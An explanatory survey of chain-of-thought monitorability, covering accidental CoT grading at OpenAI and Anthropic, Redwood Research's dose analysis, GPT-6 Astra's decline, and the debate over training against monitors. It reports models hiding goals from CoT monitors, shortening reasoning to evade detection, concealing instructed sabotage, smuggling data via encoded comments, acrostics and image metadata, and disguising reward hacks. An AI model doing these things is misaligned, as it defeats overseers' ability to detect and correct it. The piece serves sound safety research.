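Redwood Research broadly accepts this analysis. It says OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the news alone would have raised about deploying the affected models. The remaining concern is mostly that training may have removed something rare and important from the CoT. Redwood roughly estimates a 3% chance that the models learned to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things.

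Its main example is hypothetical. In 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions in its CoT that it has misaligned, power-seeking goals. The grader gives those trajectories a lower score and scores the rest as it would have without the CoT. During training, the model learns not to mention its goals, but it still has them.

The monitorability score could easily miss this. Suppose the score is based on 10,000 CoTs, ten of which mention the goals, and the monitor predicts the model's behaviour correctly 80% of the time. If all ten mentions disappear, the monitor's accuracy can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. The score's standard error is 0.4 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. Accuracy may not fall at all, because a monitor can often predict whether a model will cheat on a coding problem without any information about the model's wider goals.

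The comparison of graders could also miss an effect of the CoT on scores. Redwood thinks it plausible that two graders with different prompts, neither of which sees the CoT, disagree about 3% of the time. If so, the comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the CoT changes 1% of scores. Redwood would have liked OpenAI to publish a more direct measure, namely the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without the CoT, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training.

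Redwood thinks OpenAI can plausibly already rule out the exact scenario, because OpenAI's staff, or models that search for anomalies, may have read enough trajectories to notice frightening statements in one out of a thousand. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They might not have noticed the loss of something less blatant.

Even in this scenario, the CoT might remain useful for catching harmful acts. A model that has stopped mentioning its goals may still be unable to carry out a complicated plan without writing it out, and a monitor could then catch the plan. Redwood therefore thinks the developer's ability to detect misalignment would suffer more than its ability to stop a misaligned model.

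### How small a dose matters

In Redwood's example, the share of all trajectories in which the model mentions its goals and loses reward for it is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints 1.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is ten times too high. The printed figure is correct for a different case in one of the review's footnotes, where seeing the CoT changes 1% of the grader's scores, since 1.5% of 1% is 1.5 in 10,000.

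The slip doesn't undo the argument, because the training run was so large. OpenAI treats the run's size as commercially sensitive, but Redwood guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the footnote's case covers 1.5 billion tokens and the power-seeking example covers 150 million. If we assume, only for illustration, that the average trajectory is 10,000 tokens long, the grader was given the reasoning in 15 million trajectories and penalised a mention of the goals in 15,000 of them. Those 15,000 examples would be a substantial dataset for teaching a model to avoid one kind of sentence.

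Whether they would be enough depends on how much the model learns from each. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, when a behaviour is rare, each penalty makes it less likely by roughly the same small fraction *k*. If the model starts by mentioning its goals with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, then after *N* graded trajectories the probability is about

*p* = *p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 + *k* · *p*<sub>0</sub> · *N*)

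Here *p*<sub>0</sub> · *N* is 15,000. If each penalty reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value, the rate of mentions falls from 0.1% to about 0.006%, and a developer would have to read about 16,000 trajectories to expect to find one. If each penalty reduces it by only a hundred-thousandth, the rate falls only to about 0.087%. Mentions also become harder to remove as they become rarer, because training can only penalise those that occur.

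So a small percentage that is reassuring in a short training run can be worrying in a long one. The formula leaves out a good deal, including what the model generalises from other training, and nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of *k*. Redwood makes a similar simplification by assuming that pressure a ten-thousandth as strong as usual changes the CoT about as much as full-strength pressure on a ten-thousandth as many trajectories. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but suspects that the teams who run such training know much more.

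This is why OpenAI's experiments with deliberate CoT pressure are the most relevant part of its case. Redwood finds them compelling for the properties they measured, but notes that *k*, which Redwood calls sensitivity to CoT training, may differ from one property to another. A model might stop making occasional remarks about its goals much sooner than it changes the general tone of its reasoning. Redwood suggests repeating the experiments with rare disclosures as the target.

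Admissions of bad motives in a model's chain of thought (CoT) may be easy to train away. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research guesses that training against the CoT mostly removes what a model writes out of habit, and a model seldom needs to admit bad motives to solve its task.

How convincing OpenAI's case is also depends on what readers assume about the evidence it hasn't published. Redwood Research says the case looks very reasonable to readers who give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, somewhat weaker to those who ignore claims made without supporting evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" to those who suspect OpenAI of choosing what to report. Redwood's 80% is closest to the middle standard. Its review is better informed than an ordinary outside reading because OpenAI showed it an early draft and answered its most important questions in the final version. But Redwood still lacked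 the size of the training run, which is the most important information for assessing the argument about dose.

### Inheritance through training data

Fixing the graders does not undo their effects on models already trained, and those effects can carry over to later models. Developers often start training a new model by having it imitate outputs from older ones, through supervised fine-tuning. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes does this, so later models may inherit CoTs that are hard to monitor. It adds that OpenAI will find it very hard to identify such effects in the older models retroactively.

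At Anthropic, pressure on models' reasoning predates the recent errors. According to a footnote in Anthropic's risk update, Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. So even if a model's CoT isn't graded during its own reinforcement learning, the pressure may still affect it, because the model may have started out imitating reasoning that was shaped by that pressure.

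Rare disclosures seem especially easy to lose this way. If an older model mentions a bad motive in 0.1% of its CoTs, a set of 100,000 transcripts contains about 100 examples for its successor to imitate. If accidental grading has cut the rate to 0.006%, the set contains about six, so the successor may not learn to make such disclosures even if no grader penalises them in its own training.

Filters that read the CoT can add to the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 1,000 transcripts, the model cheats in 50 of them, and the CoT includes an admission in 40 of those 50. A filter that removes every transcript with an admission leaves 960, of which ten contain cheating. The share of transcripts with cheating falls from 5% to about 1%, as the developer wanted. But the share of cheating transcripts with an admission falls from 80% to zero, so the only examples of cheating the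 new model learns from are ones where the CoT doesn't mention it. A good filter would catch some of these from the actions alone. Still, the effect resembles that of a penalty on the CoT, even though no reinforcement learning is involved.

How much of this survives later training is uncertain. A commenter on Redwood's review suggests that training a new model to imitate an older model's CoTs could be harmful even if the older model was perfectly monitorable, because the new model might learn that reasoning ought to look nice. The commenter guesses that the effect is small when the imitation comes before reinforcement learning. Nobody in the exchange cites a measurement. An experiment could train one copy of a model on transcripts from a parent whose reasoning was graded in training, and another on transcripts from a parent whose reasoning was not. It could then give both copies the same reinforcement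 learning and compare how often they disclose misbehaviour.

Inheritance also complicates comparisons between models in the same family. If Opus 4.8 was trained on transcripts from exposed models, it is not a clean control, even though its direct exposure was low. A developer who wants a clean control may have to use a model from before the problem began, which will usually be much less capable.

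Redwood thinks spillover from rewards on the answer, the effect that Mitrani and colleagues studied, is very plausibly a bigger threat to monitorability than the small amount of direct grading at OpenAI. In the post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood makes a similar guess about why Anthropic's models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, so pressure on their answers also shapes their thinking. No public experiment on these models has tested either judgement.

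### What the incidents imply for other safeguards

The evidence from both companies mostly concerns the CoT. OpenAI measured graders' scores and CoT monitorability, and Anthropic's secret-keeping tests measure whether a model can control what it writes. These tests cannot show whether a deception probe would still work on the same models.

However, other safeguards that use the CoT as evidence can lose value even if how they work doesn't change. Anthropic based its finding that Opus 4 did not significantly sandbag (deliberately underperform on tests) primarily on a review of the model's extended thinking. Its alignment audit also included automated monitoring of written reasoning in many transcripts. If training had discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, both checks would be less informative, even though Anthropic had never trained against either. A developer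 who treats the audit and the CoT monitor as independent safeguards would count some of the same evidence twice.

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had become cautious about monitoring a model's reasoning, which it says is not in general a reliable way to detect whether the model is attempting something harmful. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on being able to monitor the model's chain of thought, which limits how much the error undermines the company's conclusions.

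Methods that read a model's activations may be less exposed to this problem. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article, reports that interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing so in its scratchpad. The tools picked up something that a CoT monitor would have missed. But this doesn't show that the error left the tools unaffected, because there is no figure for the same model trained without the error. Nor does it show that the error caused the model to leave its suspicion out of the scratchpad, since recognising a test may be simple enough that a model doesn't need to write anything down.

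OpenAI may be able to run a much better test. If the rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant differed from the original only in whether graders could see the CoT, the company has two models that isolate the effect of the error. It could run the same output monitors on both, along with probes fixed before the affected stage of training. Any consistent difference beyond the usual variation between training runs would be evidence that CoT grading affected other safeguards. The result would apply only to the small amount of CoT grading that GPT-5.4 Instant received, but it would come from a production model, which none of the experiments on held-out monitors used.

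### Testing a grader by changing only the reasoning

Redwood's post on Anthropic proposes a way to catch such errors before they affect a model. A developer samples random trajectories, changes the CoT and nothing else in each, and scores both versions. Any consistent difference in score must come from the change in reasoning.

If the grader is ordinary code that always gives the same score to the same input, one changed score proves that the reward depends on the CoT. Language-model graders can give the same input different scores, so the developer also has to score unchanged trajectories twice to learn how much variation to expect. Suppose a grader's score on a ten-point scale varies with a standard deviation of 1. To detect an average shift of 0.1 points at three standard errors, the developer needs about 1,800 pairs of scores. Detecting a shift of 0.01 points takes a hundred times as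 many. This would be expensive, but would probably still cost much less than a large training run.

The test's sensitivity depends on the replacement text. If the developer swaps one ordinary CoT for another, the test would miss the grader in Redwood's example, which changes its score only when the model mentions power-seeking goals. A more sensitive version would insert the kind of sentence a developer most wants to preserve, such as a plan to hardcode the tests or a suspicion that the task is an evaluation. A grader that deducts two points for such a sentence would then be detectable after a handful of pairs, however rarely the model writes one in training.

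A simpler check is to read what the reward code receives. Redwood thinks an inspection of 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger Anthropic error, provided the inspector knew that the CoT shouldn't be there. If 8% of episodes have the error, the chance that at least one turns up in 100 is

1 − 0.92<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.98%

The late error in Opus 4.6 affected 0.01% of samples, so the inspector would have only about a 1% chance of finding it and would need roughly 30,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%. Automated tests are better suited to finding errors this rare. Redwood also suggests auditing the end of training separately, which would raise the odds of finding an error concentrated there.

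Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks. These estimates are rough, since Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. It thinks the most likely cause is that many groups built environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure they all hid the CoT. One reader of the post considers this a solved problem in software engineering, where automated tests routinely block faulty code before release.

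Neither check detects pressure that reaches the CoT through rewards on the answer, because in that case the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Both checks also examine only the reward, so they would miss a filter that selects transcripts for a later model to imitate. A developer can test the filter in the same way, by taking a transcript that contains cheating and that the filter accepts, then adding an admission of the cheating to its CoT. If the filter now rejects the transcript, it is selecting examples of cheating that the CoT doesn't admit, and the next model will learn from them.

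## Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor with no monitor in training

A developer's next model could be harder to monitor than its last even if the developer kept the CoT away from every grader and filter. OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it doesn't think graders reading the CoT were a significant cause.

Ordinary progress can make a CoT monitor less useful even with no monitor in training, just as ordinary fine-tuning can make a fixed probe outdated. Any claim of spillover has to allow for this.

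### Instructions about how to reason

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tests how well models can control their written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), when instructed to. OpenAI calls this ability CoT controllability. The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the CoT, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The controllability score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction.

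Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 among the 13 models tested. OpenAI reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for the "current frontier" models it tested. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a much higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI may have left that model out of its range because it was about a year old by then. It is also one of the models whose reasoning Anthropic had put under some pressure in training, but one score isn't enough to show that the pressure made it more controllable.

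The models understood the instructions. When GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR", it wrote in its CoT that it had just used the word, then used it four more times. According to The Decoder, models that mostly failed to control their CoTs followed such instructions in their final output 38% to 69% of the time. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its CoT score by at most four percentage points.

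OpenAI also found that larger open models scored somewhat higher and that models scored lower when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning reduced the score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, more than tenfold. OpenAI considered all this good news for monitoring, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

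They have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three models on CoTs between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, Astra alternated between uppercase and lowercase letters throughout its CoT while solving a physics problem.

OpenAI compares CoTs of similar length because long ones are harder to control. If each sentence complies with probability *p*, independently of the others, a CoT of *n* sentences complies with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.95, that probability is 60% for ten sentences and 0.6% for a hundred. If the lengths weren't matched, a model could raise its score just by writing less.

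Controllability is only an early warning, so OpenAI also measured monitorability directly. The monitor, a second model called GPT-5.6 Sol, read a record of what Astra had done and answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

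Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most CoT lengths, both when the monitor read only the CoT and when it read everything. With the CoT-only monitor, the gap was smaller for long CoTs. Astra scored higher when the monitor read only actions and answers, partly because its answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Part of the gain also came from poorer concealment. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, but Astra was easier to catch because it used conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata.

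OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter CoTs, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. In a few settings, the gap remained even in long CoTs. On some health questions, information added to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its CoT seemed unrelated to that information. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this wording proof of deliberate obfuscation.

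OpenAI was still investigating why controllability had risen. It found that the rise occurred especially during reinforcement learning, "unlike previous models", and that it correlated with what Astra could do without written reasoning. The company was "fairly confident" that there had been no significant direct grading of the chain of thought and "quite confident" that architecture changes did not explain the rise.

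Rewards on answers and actions may spill over into the CoT even when the CoT isn't graded directly. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its grading during reinforcement learning, and those changes may also have affected Astra's CoT. Astra's monitorability fell without significant grading of its CoT, but we can't tell from this case how far it would have fallen if no safeguard had influenced the reward.

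The decline also affects other checks that rely on the CoT. Anthropic also raised this concern in its audit of Opus 4. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI relies on CoT monitoring for key evidence that Astra is aligned.

### Four factors and two proxies

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. They measured the effects on two proxies for monitorability, CoT controllability and no-CoT capability (how well the model does when it can't write out any reasoning).

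Better pretraining raised no-CoT capability. The measure of pretraining here is perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The link to no-CoT capability makes sense because, when a text gives the answer immediately after the problem, a model can predict that answer well only by working it out internally.

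The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the no-CoT capability of models fine-tuned from it. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since newer base models usually also differ in size and data. But the timing is consistent with perplexity playing a role. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, started improving with GPT-5.3, and improved enormously by GPT-6.2. Some of the decline in monitorability may therefore come from pretraining, where hiding the CoT from graders would make no difference.

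Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also raised no-CoT capability. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, which runs some layers more than once before producing a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as 200 ordinary ones. In the simplest case, for a task that needs 10,000 sequential layer computations, a model with 100 layers has to write 100 tokens, while one with 200 layers has to write only 50.

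How much this matters in Astra is disputed. Pachocki replied to critics that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The critics quoted by Understanding AI worry more about future models with many more loops. The system card's denial covers only the rise in controllability, so architecture could still have helped Astra do more without writing. Astra's no-CoT capability did increase sharply. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a CoT were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.

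Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both raise the other proxy, controllability. Model-generated data possibly does so because a new model imitates reasoning from older models that already followed instructions closely. This would be another form of inheritance, and it could occur even if nobody had ever graded the older models' CoTs.

Wang and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their CoT, though they call both proxies imperfect. GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, fits that expectation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model evades CoT monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

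Developers have some choice in how easy a model is to monitor. The Russian business outlet Инк, reporting on the November study, cites earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long CoT sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, so a company that serves millions of requests has a financial reason to choose the short CoT.

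### Why reinforcement learning went both ways

The later findings that reinforcement learning can raise controllability seem to contradict the March result for OLMo, where it lowered controllability. A difference in tests explains little of this discrepancy for Astra, because OpenAI also measured Astra with CoT-Control. OpenAI reported only the question-answering tasks, but it found that scores on those correlate closely with scores on the full suite.

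CoT length may explain some of these changes in score. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes CoTs longer. If OLMo's scores were not matched for length, they could have fallen without any change in its control over each sentence. In the calculation above, going from ten sentences to a hundred cuts the score by a factor of a hundred. If Astra's CoTs became shorter during training, an unmatched score would rise. But length can't explain the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI compared them at equal lengths.

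The models and their training probably matter more. OLMo has 7 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a reward for correct answers gives it no reason to keep following instructions about style. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow policies and guidelines as well as to solve problems, and their skill at following instructions might carry over from the answer to the CoT. Astra also started from a much stronger base model and needs its CoT less often, so it is freer to write something else there.

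Comparing OLMo with Astra can't show which of these explanations is right, because the two models differ in too many ways. OpenAI could test the explanations by applying Astra's reinforcement learning to an older base model, and the older training to Astra's base model. If controllability rose only with the newer training, the base model alone could not explain the change.

### Control without concealment

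A controllability score measures whether a model can shape its reasoning when a user asks it to. A model that writes in lowercase on request is following an instruction, which is no evidence that it would hide a bad intention unasked. Инк reports that the OpenAI researchers make the same point, and that in some tests the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors.

A high score may not even mean that the model can control reasoning it needs. One CoT-Control task asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer, which it presumably just remembered. Let *u* be the share of questions that a model can answer without a CoT, *c*<sub>1</sub> its controllability on those questions and *c*<sub>0</sub> its controllability on the rest. Its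 overall score is

*C* = *u* · *c*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *u*) · *c*<sub>0</sub>

Suppose *c*<sub>1</sub> is 80% and *c*<sub>0</sub> is 5% for both an old and a new model. If *u* is 20% for the old model and 70% for the new one, the score rises from 20% to 57.5%, even though both models have the same control over necessary reasoning. Reporting scores for the two groups of questions separately would show whether this had happened. OpenAI's finding that Astra can't conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text suggests that a rise in *u* may be part of the explanation.

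Direct tests of evasion are more informative, and some of Astra's results are worrying. When OpenAI told Astra only that a CoT monitor was present, it sometimes shortened its CoT disproportionately and escaped detection. In another test, OpenAI instructed models to commit sabotage during a real coding task and hide it. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the CoT, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that was designed for the test and read the whole record. These results show what Astra can do under instruction or when it knows about a monitor, but they don't measure how often it would hide misbehaviour of its own.

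Low controllability also doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning will stay easy to monitor. In experiments by Mitrani and colleagues, small Qwen models stopped mentioning leaked answers because training made such mentions less likely. This can happen even if a model can't change its reasoning on request.

### Separating decline from spillover

A developer again needs a control run to measure how much of a decline is spillover, this time by training the new model without the monitor penalty. The previous model can't serve as the control because its pretraining, architecture and data may all differ. The numbers below are invented g-mean² scores for a held-out CoT monitor.

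| Model | Monitor penalty in training | All CoTs | CoTs of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | No | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New model | No | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| New model | Yes | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The middle row shows that 0.16 of the 0.28 fall between the first and last rows would have occurred without the penalty, which leaves 0.12 for spillover. A developer who compared only the first and last rows might attribute the whole fall to the penalty.

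Comparing CoTs of equal length can hide spillover as well as reveal it. The effect of the penalty shrinks to 0.02 in this comparison because the penalty mostly made the model write less. But the shorter CoTs are a result of the penalty, and the monitor misses the misbehaviour they leave out. The figure for all CoTs therefore measures the damage, which the equal-length figure helps explain.

The general decline could also make spillover larger. A model that seldom needs its CoT will probably produce more attempts that reveal nothing, so reinforcement learning will have more evasions to strengthen. The same penalty might then harm Astra more than it would have harmed GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing this requires a fourth model, the previous one trained with the penalty. If it scored 0.77 in the example, the penalty would have lowered the old model's score by 0.03 and the new model's by 0.12.

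OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations of monitorability both during training and before deployment, so the company already has much of what such an experiment needs. It would mainly need to add a second training run. Splitting the runs at a late checkpoint would take less compute, but it would miss any spillover that takes longer to develop.

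## Which monitors to train against and which to hold out

Until a developer publishes an experiment of that kind on a frontier model, the choice of which monitors to train against has to rest on small studies and on arguments, many of them made in blog posts and comment threads. Some researchers would keep every monitor of a model's thinking out of training. Others would train against some monitors and reserve the rest as checks. A more permissive group would train against many good detectors at once, or respond to a detection by changing the training instead of adding a penalty.

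### Keeping monitors of thought out of training

The best-known argument for the strict policy comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk. In a 2022 passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He reasons that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are merely harder to detect.

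Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turns this into a rule. If a model produces output X by method M, and developers analyse M with technique T, they may train on X, but "Never [M], never [T]." Developers use T to detect misbehaviour, he argues, and a model trained on T learns to defeat it.

OpenAI's policy is narrower, since it covers only direct grading of the CoT during reinforcement learning. OpenAI kept the policy after discovering that it had accidentally graded CoTs, because it still expects that enough pressure on the CoT would reduce monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a softer norm, which is to avoid training CoTs to "look nice", all else equal.

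A developer can shape a CoT without grading it. Deliberative alignment, which Apollo Research has studied as a way to reduce covert behaviour, teaches a model to cite and apply a written specification of what it should and shouldn't do. The model first imitates examples of such reasoning, so training shapes the CoT even if no grader reads it later. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* had access to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. They report that the CoTs from those checkpoints had less of the strange repetition seen in the released model, but don't claim this proves that the imitation caused the repetition.

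Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, objects to the strict rule. All training optimizes some proxy for what the developer wants, and he sees "no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals should be forbidden". Some goals may also be easier to specify through a model's internals, such as getting the model to behave well for the right reasons and not because it knows someone is watching.

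In a reply in the comments, Bronson Schoen gives a reason for treating them differently. Activations produce the CoT, which influences the answer. If a developer trains on answers and the misbehaviour disappears, the developer can check the CoT, and then the activations, to see whether it is gone. A developer who trains on the activations has nothing further upstream to check. Schoen also thinks AI companies have the burden of proof backwards, because they tend to assume that a useful method is harmless until someone shows that it causes obfuscation.

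John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, would go further than Mowshowitz. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes his view that even rewarding outputs that look good to people is a mistake, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods companies now use to make models helpful and safe.

The strict policy assumes that training on outputs damages monitors that read a model's reasoning much less than training against those monitors would. The Mitrani experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption, though it lacked the control run needed to measure the effect. The policy would be unnecessary if a model graded on both its answers and its reasoning turned out no harder to monitor than an otherwise identical model graded only on its answers.

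Some rewards on the CoT may be harmless, which would also count against a blanket ban. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues, which suggests that rewarding the CoT reduces monitorability mainly when that reward conflicts with the reward for the output. A reward for readable English might therefore be safe, while a penalty for admitting to a hack that increases the output reward might not be. An unchanged monitorability score wouldn't fully establish that a reward is safe, because in Redwood Research's scenario a model stops mentioning rare misaligned goals while its score stays the same.

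### The price of hiding

Another view is that the harm depends on how easily a model can hide a feature without impairing its own reasoning. If a model can change what a probe reads without performing worse, training against the probe will probably teach it to do so. But if the probe reads something the model needs to misbehave successfully, hiding that feature also undermines the misbehaviour.

The monitor only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. Nanda makes a similar point when he writes that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, generally takes the path of least resistance.

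In the Aether Research coding environment, a model that switched from undetected hacks to honest work lost about 0.4 in average reward. Hiding a hack barely reduced reward, because a model can hardcode an answer without writing about it. If a different hack needed a long written plan and worked only half the time without one, the hidden version would earn 0.5. Honest work earns 0.6, so penalizing detected hacks would favour honesty in that case.

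An experiment on hallucination fits this account. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post from Aether Research, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting false claims. When used together with the probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, and the probes still worked on it. The post suggests that honesty was easy to find here because the model could state what it knew and otherwise admit ignorance. But the researchers also took precautions, such as running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the ease of finding honesty may not fully explain the result.

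Before training, developers can't simply look up how hard it is for a model to hide the feature or to give up the misbehaviour. Hiding also gets easier as models come to need their CoT less, so a penalty that made one model honest could teach its successor to hide. Anyone who relies on this argument should be able to explain in advance why hiding the feature is harder than giving up the misbehaviour, and probably few developers could.

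The argument extends to other safeguards only with a further assumption about spillover, that if a model can't hide from one monitor without performing much worse, it also won't lose the evidence other monitors read without performing much worse. A good test would use hacks that the model can't carry out without its CoT. If a penalty removed the evidence from the CoT and the hacks still worked as well, hiding reduced performance less than the argument assumes.

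### Training on some monitors and reserving others

The case for dividing monitors between training and evaluation is that a passing score means little once a developer has trained against the monitor that gives it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore treats the choice as which proxies to use for training and which to keep for evaluation.

*Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* endorses a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who says developers must keep some test out of training and adds that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either". He thinks the CoT is the best candidate, though he would prefer to have several such tests.

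The Aether post likewise favours training on probes over training on CoT monitors. A developer who trains on one probe can hold out others, fitted to different data or different layers, and can fit new ones afterwards. But if a computation moves out of the CoT and into the activations, no CoT monitor will catch it. People can also read a CoT directly, which they can't do with activations.

Others divide the monitors in roughly the same way for different reasons. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) argue that probes can reward good internal processes as well as good outputs, but acknowledge that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a target. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, the blogger williawa expects alignment to come from training on interpretability tools but calls training the CoT to look nice "very stupid". One commenter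 on the Aether post, who thinks the real danger is using up every reliable method, would accept the reverse arrangement, in which developers train on the CoT and hold out uncorrelated tools for reading internals.

The way a probe enters training also matters. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the update follows

∇*J* = E[ *A*(*y*) · ∇ log π(*y*) ]

where *y* is a response, π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes it, and *A*(*y*) is its advantage. A probe penalty changes *A*(*y*), which is a single number. It makes some responses less likely, but it contains no information about how to write the same response with different activations. If the developer adds the probe's score to the training loss and differentiates through the probe, each update does contain that information.

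Reinforcement learning may therefore be safer for the probe itself, but a commenter on Nanda's post guesses that it is worse for the other safeguards, because differentiating through a probe might break only that probe, whereas reinforcement learning might find behaviour that many probes miss. The formula partly supports this worry. If the pressure acts mainly on which responses the model writes, it acts on the same text that CoT monitors and output monitors read. In Aether's own runs, training against a probe made language-model monitors worse, which is a reason to be careful about training against probes while reserving the CoT for monitoring.

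Nanda is more concerned about developers regularly refitting the probe during training, say every 100 steps, than about them training against a frozen one. With a frozen probe, he expects that they could probably fit a new one at the end. A commenter replies that if a new probe can follow the shift in a model's representations, new probes will probably be able to follow later shifts too. Nanda answers that repeated refitting puts pressure on "the property of being probeable". The one experiment described earlier that kept updating a harmfulness probe gives the commenter some support, because new linear probes worked about as well on the trained models as on the originals, but it covered only one kind of harm.

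Repeated retraining also wears out a held-out monitor, in a way that Beren Millidge, cited in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, compares to multiple testing in statistics. Suppose a held-out monitor misses 10% of misaligned models, and a developer who keeps retraining produces ten of them in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

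Bringing this down to about 10% would require a monitor that misses only 1% of misaligned models. Millidge suggests giving proportionally more scrutiny to models that have been through more rounds of fine-tuning. He also suggests keeping some tools entirely in reserve and abandoning the whole process if any of them finds a problem.

A held-out monitor also has to be reliable enough to be useful. Nanda writes that he knows of no lie detectors he trusts and that it isn't settled whether interpretability is useful as a test set. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* says of using lie detectors to train models that "the research is not there yet". But it also points out that without effective lie detection, developers who rely on alignment tests have to trust that models can't game those tests.

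Training against some monitors and holding out the others works only if the held-out monitors can still detect misbehaviour afterwards. The Aether results already count against assuming this for every pair. The policy would look much worse if a controlled experiment on a large model showed that live probes, CoT monitors and output monitors all deteriorated whenever any one of them was in the reward. If only some pairs fail together, the policy can still work, but the developer has to find out which pairs those are.

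### Strong detectors and targeted changes

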